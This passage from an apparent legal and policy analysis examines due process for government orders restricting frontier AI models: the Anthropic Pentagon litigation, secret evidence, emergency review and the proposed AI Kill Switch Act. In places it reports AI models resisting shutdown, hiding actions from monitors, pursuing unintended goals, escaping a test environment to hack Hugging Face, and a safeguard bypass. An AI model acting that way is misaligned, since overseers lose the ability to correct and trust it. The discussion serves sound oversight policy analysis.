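The majority found that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to change his mind. The majority also found that due process allowed him to hear from Anthropic after the exclusion because he had needed to act quickly. On free speech, it thought he had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

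Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

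On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

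The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so Anthropic's victory in California has not returned Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain.

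### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. One covers an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system, which is a much narrower category than the other's "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Neither was plausibly necessary to protect military systems, which made it easier to conclude that they were meant as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain and Hegseth's later refusal to reconsider it.

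The two courts did disagree on the constitutional claims, though. Whether Hegseth punished Anthropic for its speech depends on what he would have done if the company had rejected his terms privately. The D.C. Circuit majority could point out that his ultimatum was about a contract term. Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had caused no security concern for two years, and that officials' posts and Michael's memo dwelt on Anthropic's public statements. Under the test she applied, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way even without those statements, and it had not. Lin's explanation fits the evidence better, because a private refusal would have given the Pentagon a reason to change suppliers but not an obvious reason to call Anthropic "hostile".

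The majority's view of notice is also open to criticism, because an agency has little reason to give notice in time if it can cure the lack of notice by rejecting the company's arguments later. Hegseth had already announced in February, "This decision is final." Anthropic's reply led the government to stop claiming that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation, but the government kept the designation and defended it on other grounds.

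The broad reading of the 2018 law would matter most if Congress used similar words in a law about releasing models. Every AI company can change how its next model behaves. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, but that description applies equally to Claude's competitors. If a definition covers every developer, a court has no way to use it to ask why the government picked one of them.

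### Ralls, Xiaomi and the Chinese company lists

Two earlier cases show what courts can require without reading secret evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had been able to present its case to the committee, but nobody had told it what evidence it needed to answer.

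In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated Ralls's right to due process. Before taking the company's property, the government had to tell it about the decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not order the government to disclose classified evidence, and it did not consider whether the company's wind farms were a threat. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

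*Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021) was about the quality of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The listing would soon have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The Pentagon relied mainly on the company's investment in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government for services to socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that ordinary consumer electronics increasingly used both technologies and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award. He blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi two months later.

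Courts applied both lessons again in August 2026, in cases about a newer list of Chinese military companies. According to *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), the Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, "without prior warning or opportunity to be heard". The D.C. Circuit reversed a lower court's ruling for the Pentagon. The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it reply, but left the company on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

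WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, had more success in court. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the company's listing because all three reasons given for it were factually deficient. McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*, reports that the D.C. Circuit rejected the drone maker DJI's due process claim and sent one other issue back, leaving DJI on the list.

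A developer facing a restriction order might therefore do better to challenge the reasons for it than the lack of notice, since winning on notice may bring only a chance to argue with the same officials. But the developer often needs notice first, because it cannot show that a reason is wrong without knowing the reason.

### Three kinds of secret

In disputes about frontier models, "sensitive information" can mean at least three things, and officials should say which one they are protecting.

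An intelligence source is a person or technical method that gives the government information about a rival or criminal group. If officials revealed that a Chinese group had used a model, the group might identify the source. The source could be in danger for decades, so officials may have to keep the information even from the developer.

Company secrets include training methods, unreleased products and customers' names. Disclosure would hurt the company that owns them, mostly by helping its competitors, and many of these secrets lose their value within months. They are an odd reason to withhold evidence about a model from its own developer. They matter more when an agency compares the model with a competitor's, or when a rival or a public interest group challenges an approval.

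Details that would help someone misuse a model include the wording that bypasses its safeguards and any unrepaired software flaws the model has found. Criminals could use these details within hours, but the developer needs them to fix the problem. If officials keep a bypass secret from the developer, they leave the model more dangerous. Once the developer has fixed the bypass and checked for close variants, there is usually much less reason for secrecy.

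A single report might identify an informant, describe how a group bypassed a model's safeguards, and include confidential data from the developer's customers. Officials can still separate these parts. If they classify the whole report to protect the informant, they also hide the bypass from the engineers who could stop it.

### Ways of reviewing secret evidence

The simplest tool is an unclassified summary, which gives the challenger the main allegation but leaves out how the government knows. A useful standard comes from a 1980 US law on criminal trials, which allows a summary to replace classified evidence only if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to make a defence. "We believe a foreign group used three customer accounts in May" might meet that standard because the developer could check its logs, while "We have concerns about foreign access" would fail because it gives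 the developer nothing specific to check.

The government writes the summary and may leave out whatever helps the other side, so someone independent needs to compare it with the original.

A judge can check a national security claim by reading the secret evidence in private. The challenger learns nothing directly, but the judge may spot an exaggeration or order officials to disclose more. However, the judge hears from only one side and may not recognize a mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. The government fought for years to keep its reasons secret. The agent discovered his error only when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him in 2013. A judge who saw only the completed form would probably have accepted it as correct.

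Lawyers with security clearance can provide some of the challenge that is missing when a party cannot see the evidence against it. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, for example, have read classified evidence in a secure building but could not freely discuss it with their clients, so they might know exactly what the government alleged but not whether it was true. The government also decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms that had represented his opponents, and some of the firms went to court to fight the orders.

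Large AI companies are better placed than most challengers to contest secret evidence because some already do classified work. An agency could show the evidence to Anthropic's lawyers and to a few of its cleared engineers, who could check whether the alleged attack was technically possible. This would not help a small customer such as Legion LegalTech. It would also be unsuitable if the government suspected someone inside the AI company.

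The United Kingdom uses special advocates, security-vetted lawyers who represent a person's interests in the parts of a hearing that the person cannot attend. Parliament introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and extended their use to ordinary civil claims in 2013. The advocate can talk freely with the person before reading the secret evidence, but normally needs the court's permission to talk with them afterwards.

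An advocate can therefore argue that the government should disclose more, or that its evidence is weak, but cannot easily ask the person for an innocent explanation. Britain's highest court partly addressed this in 2009, when it ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which severely restricted their movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. That case concerned personal liberty, so a company might not get the same protection. In an AI case, the advocate would also need a vetted technical expert, or could miss important errors.

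Protective orders suit company secrets better. Under such an order, a court or agency lets the other side's lawyers and outside experts read confidential documents and penalizes them if they pass anything on. The US Commerce Department has a similar system for disputes over unfairly cheap imports, in which lawyers for one company can read a competitor's confidential costs and prices. These outside representatives may see nearly everything, but the challenger's own staff usually cannot. This is a limitation in AI, where independent experts are scarce. Protective orders also give the public no access to the confidential documents.

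Courts can combine these methods. In 2012 a federal appeals court reviewed the Treasury's use of classified evidence to freeze an Oregon charity's assets. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity a summary of the evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. The court still upheld the freeze because it thought neither step would have changed the result. As in Anthropic's case, the judges were guessing how the charity might have answered evidence it had never seen.

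### What a summary can safely disclose

Officials may say that they cannot explain why a model is dangerous without helping people misuse it. This is sometimes true of a particular detail but rarely of a whole explanation. The table shows one way an agency could divide its evidence.

| Information | Public | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The type of harm, such as cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Test results, with a comparison to other models | Yes, as totals | Yes, including individual tasks |
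| How often a bypass works | Usually, after a short delay for repairs | Yes |
| The wording of the bypass | No | Yes |
| A software flaw the model found | After its maintainers have fixed it | Yes, through a secure channel |
| The pathogen or laboratory step the model helps with | Usually not | Yes, to vetted staff |
| How officials obtained the information | Not if it would expose a source | Not if it would expose a source |

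System cards already include much of this information without instructions for an attack. Security researchers also routinely report a flaw to the maintainers first and publish the details after it is fixed.

Biology is a harder test, because simply naming a pathogen might give someone an idea. Even so, an agency could publish something like this invented example:

> Model M substantially helps people with basic training in biology plan work with a dangerous pathogen. In our test, 14 of 40 people using the model produced a plan that experts judged workable, compared with 5 of 40 using a search engine and older models. We have given the transcripts to vetted staff at the developer. We are withholding the pathogen's name and the steps because they could guide an attacker. We will review this decision in 60 days.

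An outside scientist could find several weaknesses in this without learning anything dangerous. The difference between the groups is 22.5 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 40. The summary omits whether the experts knew which plans came from people using the model. People who write a workable plan may also still fail in the laboratory. The developer's staff could also check whether the answers in the transcripts were correct.

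Even a careful summary carries risks. Attackers could learn from it that Model M is worth trying, though the restriction itself would already suggest that. Readers might also combine several summaries that are harmless on their own. If an agency named the general type of pathogen in one order and the type of laboratory work in another, the two together could reveal what it had meant to hide. Officials would need to compare each new summary with earlier ones, and sometimes delay publishing it until the developer had fixed the safeguards.

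In a few cases, any useful summary would expose the secret. If only three people knew that a group had gained access to a model, mentioning the access could identify the informant. Officials could then publish little more than the restriction, its legal basis and a date for reconsidering the secrecy, and an independent reviewer would have to examine the rest. The suspected Chinese access to Claude Mythos may have been such a case, but the bypass of Claude Fable 5 was not, since Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order.

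## Emergency orders and review afterwards

If officials learn that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, they can't spend two weeks exchanging evidence with its developer before acting. US law lets a government act first in an emergency and hear the affected party afterwards, as long as the hearing comes soon enough to be useful. A timely hearing is hard to achieve for frontier models because an ordinary court case can last longer than the time between one model and the next.

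### Acting first

The classic case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago*, concerned 47 barrels of poultry in a Chicago warehouse. City inspectors decided that the poultry had gone bad and demanded that the company hand it over to be destroyed, relying on an ordinance that required anyone storing food to keep it wholesome. The company refused, and the city stopped deliveries to and from the warehouse.

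The company argued that it should get a hearing before the city destroyed the food. The Court disagreed in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), because the owner could sue afterwards. In that lawsuit the inspectors would have to pay for the poultry unless they proved that it was bad, and their opinion alone would not be enough.

A developer whose model is wrongly restricted has no equally good remedy, because it cannot recover lost sales under the Administrative Procedure Act. But officials can lift the restriction, while they cannot restore destroyed poultry. The main question is therefore how long the developer has to wait.

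The Court considered a delay of up to 90 days in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for lying to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that.

The Court unanimously upheld this procedure. Depositors needed quick protection, and the indictment gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless, because a grand jury had already found probable cause. The Court added that the banker also had an interest in a decision made without "excessive haste". It said how long a delay is acceptable depends on the harm the delay causes, the government's reason for it, and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong.

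Under the original 1966 law, the FDIC could suspend an indicted banker with no hearing at all, and a federal court held in 1976 that this was unconstitutional. Congress responded by adding those deadlines, along with a standard for suspensions, a hearing and a duty to state the basis for any decision against the banker.

An agency restricting a frontier model will rarely have anything like an indictment to rely on. The closest equivalent might be an outside evaluator's confirmation, before the agency issues its order, that a bypass works. Without such an independent check, *Mallen* gives less support for a 90-day wait.

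A shorter suspension can also be unlawful if the hearing comes too late. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing. But it found a due process violation because the law did not guarantee a prompt decision afterwards, so he might have served all 15 days before anyone ruled on whether he deserved the suspension. Anthropic was in a similar position when the order against Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days and ended before any independent review.

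### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Courts usually decide how much procedure is due, and when, by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled and stopped paying him. He argued that he should have had a full hearing first. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the Court, weighed three factors:

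- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra procedure would reduce it;
- the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost. He would receive back pay if he eventually won, and disability benefits are not limited to poor people, so most recipients could probably manage for a while. Powell also thought doctors' reports were reliable enough to make a full hearing less useful.

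However, before the payments stopped, the agency told Eldridge its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and let him reply in writing. The case therefore supports postponing a full hearing more than postponing an explanation.

The private interest in a model shutdown is stronger than Eldridge's in one respect, because the developer and its customers won't receive the equivalent of back pay. A large developer can survive a few weeks without one product, but a small company that depends on the model might not. Powell also considered how long a wrongful loss could last, which for someone like Eldridge was more than a year.

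The risk of error is probably higher for a model than for a disability claim, because tests of a new model are far less routine than medical examinations and testers often disagree. Even a day of written argument could help. With a day to respond before the June order, Anthropic could have tried the reported technique on other companies' models, as it later did, and shown officials the results.

The public interest depends on how quickly the harm would occur. If criminals are already using a bypass, a delay of hours could matter. But officials spent 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and they could have sent the company their evidence then. An emergency usually justifies postponing a hearing, but much less often justifies withholding the reasons, because officials need to have worked those out before acting anyway.

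Congress followed this pattern in the 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit explained in its September ruling that the law normally requires notice before an exclusion. An agency head can "temporarily delay" notice for an urgent national security reason, but must then give the company notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable".

### What would trigger a shutdown order

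No comparable law covers shutting down a model that is on sale to the public. Rozenshtein complained about this after the Fable 5 order. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the complaint as being that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when to use it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill (H.R. 9917), would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The text on Lieu's website is a draft from 13 July.

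Outside testing, four kinds of event would count:

- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

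The trigger is narrow in that DHS must determine that an incident "has occurred", so it could not act on a prediction. Yet three of the four events require no actual harm. Under a literal reading of the definition, a coding agent that deleted a file without permission and hid the deletion might qualify. The bill partly corrects for this by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident. For instance, DHS could suspend a single account without restricting anyone else's access.

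The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each new model counts as a separate technology, the revenue requirement could exclude a model for its first months on the market, when its risks are least familiar. DHS could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires it to do every year.

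The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Fable 5 dispute, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill probably would not have covered either event. The Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards were testing the model, and nobody has reported that the bypass caused deaths or large losses.

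The hack began during an OpenAI test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, and that one of the models involved was unreleased. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agent broke out of its controlled environment. The bill would be clearer if it covered tests that harm anyone outside them.

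### Two days, five days and sixty days

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and its silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, apparently without asking DHS first.

Suppose DHS had issued such an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received the letter about Fable 5. The company would have had until Sunday afternoon to write its petition. DHS could have ignored it until the following Friday, and Anthropic would have had until 11 August to go to court.

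The petition would be hard to write because the bill does not require DHS to give the company its reasons. DHS would have to report its determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require that the company receive a copy. The Administrative Procedure Act would help a little, because an agency that refuses a written request must normally state its grounds briefly, but the company would receive no grounds if DHS never answered.

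Customers would get a notice from the company explaining how the order might affect them, but they could not appeal it themselves. The bill lets only the "covered entity" that received the order go to court. The tobacco law that helped e-cigarette retailers reach the Supreme Court lets "any person adversely affected" go to court, and Congress could use the same words here.

The bill also sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a model could stay off the market for as long as the D.C. Circuit took to rule. A company would be entitled to a hearing before DHS fined it for disobeying the order, but not before DHS shut down its product. This is odd but makes some sense, because DHS can delay a fine but not its response to an emergency. Still, the fine could reach $20 million a day, so few companies would risk ignoring an order they thought was unlawful.

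Even so, the bill would give developers more recourse than export control law does. The bill does not exempt DHS from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court could presumably apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test and ask whether the order was proportionate.

### Arguments over the bill

The bill's supporters mainly argue that someone must be able to stop a dangerous system. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence against relying on developers' voluntary commitments. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the bill to brakes, which let people drive fast. He expects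 developers with reliable controls to win customers in riskier markets.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the required shutdown ability to a backdoor. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device, developed by the National Security Agency in 1993, that guaranteed the government access. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in it. The article warns that attackers could likewise use a kill switch to disable banks or power grids that run on AI agents, and that foreign governments would avoid American AI. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also argues that a kill switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

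The backdoor comparison is weak for models that people use over the internet. Their developers can already cut off access, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and the bill would leave the company in control of the shutdown. The worry about essential services is more serious. The bill directs DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the option of moving users to a backup or older model, when it writes the rules on shutdown ability, but does not repeat either instruction for emergency orders.

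CyberScoop's article also objects that the bill gives DHS's cybersecurity agency too much discretion, and that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier make the related criticism that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when this would be justified. An independent reviewer could settle some of these questions case by case, but the bill doesn't provide one before a case reaches court.

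In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will set the House's agenda from January.

### How aviation law handles emergencies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate. An appeal normally suspends the revocation, but under 49 U.S.C. 44709(e) the FAA can make it take effect immediately by declaring an emergency. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review the emergency finding. The Board must decide within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the revocation is suspended during the appeal.

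| | AI Kill Switch Act | Aviation law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to request quick review | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Who decides | The department that issued the order | An independent board |
| Time for a decision | Five days | Five days |
| What the 60-day limit applies to | The company's petition to the court | The Board's final decision on the appeal |

The numbers are the same, so the drafters of the AI bill may have borrowed them. If so, they left out the independent board and changed the 60-day limit from a deadline for the reviewer to a deadline for the company.

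The five-day aviation review is fairly shallow. For many years, the Board's judges assumed at this stage that the FAA's allegations were true and asked only whether they would justify immediate action. A pilot wrongly accused of flying drunk would have had to wait for the full appeal to prove the accusation false. An AI reviewer that made the same assumption could have spotted an exaggerated conclusion in the Fable 5 dispute, but it would have needed to look at the evidence, at least briefly, to spot a faulty test.

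The Board can also draw on many earlier cases and a settled body of safety rules, while a reviewer of AI orders would at first have neither. Five days might be enough to repeat a disputed test or run it on a competitor's model, but not to forecast how criminals would use a new ability.

### When acting first is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows when officials should act before they are sure, and how much a quick review is worth. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If it is, restricting it prevents H dollars of harm each day. If it is not, restricting it costs L dollars a day in lost benefits. Acting at once is justified when the expected harm prevented exceeds the expected loss:

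pH > (1 − p)L

Suppose H is $50 million and L is $10 million. The two sides are equal when p is L ÷ (H + L), or one in six. Officials who think there is a 30% chance of danger should restrict the model, even though it is probably safe. Each day of restriction prevents an expected $15 million of harm (0.3 × $50 million) and costs an expected $7 million (0.7 × $10 million).

Now suppose an independent reviewer always reaches the right answer. The table gives the expected cost of mistakes before the review ends.

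| | Review ends on day 5 | Review ends on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model during the review | $35 million | $420 million |
| Leave it available during the review | $75 million | $900 million |

Restricting the model first has a lower expected cost whether the review takes 5 days or 60. But finishing the review on day 5 instead of day 60 saves an expected $385 million, because a safe model returns to the market 55 days sooner. That is much more than officials save by choosing correctly whether to restrict the model during a five-day review.

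All these figures are invented, and real officials would struggle to estimate them. H is especially easy to exaggerate, because it is only the harm the restriction prevents, not all the harm people could do with the model. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, H may be close to zero even for a dangerous model. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5. L can also include damage to security, if defenders lose a tool they were using to find flaws.

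### Mistaken reviewers and irreversible harm

A reviewer with only five days will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the quick review is wrong 10% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe, and a full review corrects any mistake on day 60. The quick review still saves 55 × (0.7 × 0.9 × $10 million − 0.3 × 0.1 × $50 million), or $264 million. The first product is the benefit of releasing safe models early, and the second is the harm from releasing dangerous ones by mistake.

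The saving falls to $143 million if the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, and disappears at an error rate of about 32%. With these numbers, a quick review is worth having even if it is far from perfect, but a reviewer who did little better than guess would make things worse.

Irreversible harm can change the result. Suppose that returning a dangerous model to the market would also cause a single permanent loss, such as an attack that destroys irreplaceable records. With a 10% error rate, there is a 3% chance (0.3 × 0.1) that the model is dangerous and the reviewer wrongly releases it. The quick review would no longer be worthwhile if the permanent loss exceeded about $8.8 billion ($264 million ÷ 0.03).

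A reviewer could reduce this danger by lifting only part of an order. For example, the reviewer might restore ordinary uses of the model on day 5 and leave cybersecurity requests blocked until the full review. The reviewer could also require stronger evidence before restoring uses that could do permanent damage.

The case for acting early is clearest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, other people can copy them and run the model, so an order to the developer achieves very little. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model's weights would cause $10 billion of harm, and that delaying a safe release for a five-day review would cost $50 million. If the review would catch the danger, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 200. The earlier threshold of 1 in 6 was for a model that stays on the company's servers, where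 officials can still intervene later.

This reasoning could justify almost any delay if officials are allowed to assume an enormous loss. They should have to explain what the irreversible harm is, how the weights would contribute to it, and what reviewers could learn in the time available.

### Court cases and model releases

Anthropic's challenge to its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain shows how long even a fast court case can take. The company petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March 2026, and the court agreed to expedite the case. It heard arguments on 19 May and ruled on 25 September, 200 days after the petition. In late November, Morse was still waiting to learn whether the full court would rehear the case. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and, about five months later, its successor, Fable 5.2.

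If the model was safe and each day of delay cost the public $10 million, a 200-day wait would cost $2 billion. The developer might also gain little from winning, because customers would by then want a newer model. It would still benefit from a ruling that limited future orders, but it might prefer to spend its time and money on the next release.

For most restriction orders, the court's decision on whether to grant a stay would therefore be the one that matters. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request to DHS does not suspend an order, but the Act does not stop the D.C. Circuit from suspending it. Courts can decide requests for a stay quickly. In Anthropic's other case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days after the company sued.

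A judge considering a stay asks whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm while waiting, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. Lost money often does not count as irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit held in 1985 that a recoverable financial loss may qualify only if it threatens the existence of the business. A developer could reply that it cannot recover lost sales from the government, but the same ruling requires any harm to be certain and great, which is hard for a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI to show. A small customer could show it more easily, but under the AI Kill Switch Act it could not bring the case.

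Congress could write a more suitable test. It could tell the court to compare the probable harm from the model with the probable loss from the order, and to treat lost sales and lost access as real harms because nobody will repay them. It could also require the court to rule on a stay within, say, ten days, which would leave the judges more time for the harder legal questions.

### Orders that lapse unless someone confirms them

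A challenger who wants a stay must persuade a court to act, whereas an expiry date puts that burden on the government. Federal judges work under such a rule when they issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason.

Food law has a similar rule. Since 2002 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to detain suspect food for up to 30 days. If the owner appeals, the order ends unless the agency offers a hearing and confirms the order within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows five days but treats an unanswered appeal as refused, so a busy department could keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

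An expiry date creates the opposite risk, that a dangerous model returns because an official missed a deadline. In the example above, each day of that mistake would cost $50 million. The law could allow one short extension if the agency showed that it needed a few more days to finish a particular test. It could also let the reviewer keep the most dangerous functions blocked in the meantime.

Renewals of emergency orders can become routine. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force because presidents have renewed it every year. A restriction order should therefore need confirmation from outside the agency that issued it, based on current evidence about the model and its competitors. The agency should also have to show new evidence before replacing an expired order with an almost identical one.

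A 14-day order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have expired on 26 June, the day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 off the market. To keep the restriction on Fable 5, he would have had to explain to an independent reviewer why it was still too dangerous to sell even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

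## Regulatory capture and political favouritism

Companies and politicians can exploit the procedure for releasing or restricting models in three ways. Officials may favour or punish a particular company, an industry may shape the standards because it has most of the expertise, and a wealthy company may use petitions and appeals to delay a rival or wear down the regulator. Reasons and appeals make favouritism harder, because an independent reviewer can catch an official who restricts a model for a bad reason. They do much less to limit the influence that comes from expertise, and they can give companies more opportunities to cause delay.

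A decision can please a company without being the result of regulatory capture. Tai (2019) counts industry influence only where it shifts a policy, so giving the regulator information or getting on well with its staff does not count on its own. Tai also quotes another scholar's warning that a powerful group's support for a policy "does not necessarily imply that it is wrong".

### Favours and punishments

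When officials state a reason for a decision, they commit themselves to treating similar companies alike, which makes it harder to punish just one of them. An appeal lets a company ask why officials singled it out, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's alleged retaliation.

Favours are harder to challenge because the company that receives one will not complain. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute* (September 2025) describes internal EPA emails. According to the campaign group, they show that appointees with industry ties arranged a way for polluters to request exemptions from clean air standards. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Records Show Industry Sway On Toxic Emissions Rollback* relays a similar report that manufacturers of coke, a fuel made from coal, helped the agency build its case for delaying a rule that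 applied to them. Outsiders needed the internal documents to learn who had helped write the agency's stated reasons.

Officials can also favour an AI company without issuing any order. They could finish testing one company's model in a week and keep a critic's model waiting for a month. Neither company would have a final agency action to challenge, and outsiders cannot compare the waiting times while the August framework remains secret. Lutnick's remark that Anthropic had "done what we asked" could mean that the company had fixed a dangerous flaw or that it had become more obedient, and no one can tell which without published criteria.

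### Influence through expertise

Most research on industry influence looks at how agencies make general rules, which the public can comment on before they become final. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the content of the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. Businesses filed 57% of the comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

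However, an agency may have settled most of a rule before opening it for comment. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) therefore follows 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from the first recorded contacts to the revisions made after each rule was final, using the agency's own logs of letters, calls and meetings.

| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
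| Formal comments, per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The EPA made an average of 13 significant changes to each rule after receiving comments, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (correlation of 0.56).

These figures do not prove that the rules ended up too weak. The researchers counted changes without measuring how much each one mattered, and they assumed that industry had asked for the changes that weakened the rules. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, to leave room for concessions. Even so, a ratio of more than 100 to 1 in early contacts is hard to dismiss, especially for rules about public health.

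Administrative law seems to have contributed to the imbalance. An agency that changes a proposal too much may have to start the comment period again, so it has a reason to settle the details in advance with the people most likely to sue. Murphy (2014) argues that this deprives public interest groups of information they need to influence the outcome. An agency must also respond to every important comment, and a well-funded company can submit so much technical detail that smaller groups cannot follow the argument. A duty to give reasons may therefore produce a long document that mostly answers the industry's points.

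Courts corrected little of this. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules. However, the EPA issued 73% of the rules under court orders enforcing deadlines it had missed, and environmental groups probably brought most or all of those cases. Such cases cost little to bring because the group only has to show that the law set a date and the agency missed it. The groups could therefore force the EPA to issue rules but had much less influence over their content.

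### Petitions against rivals

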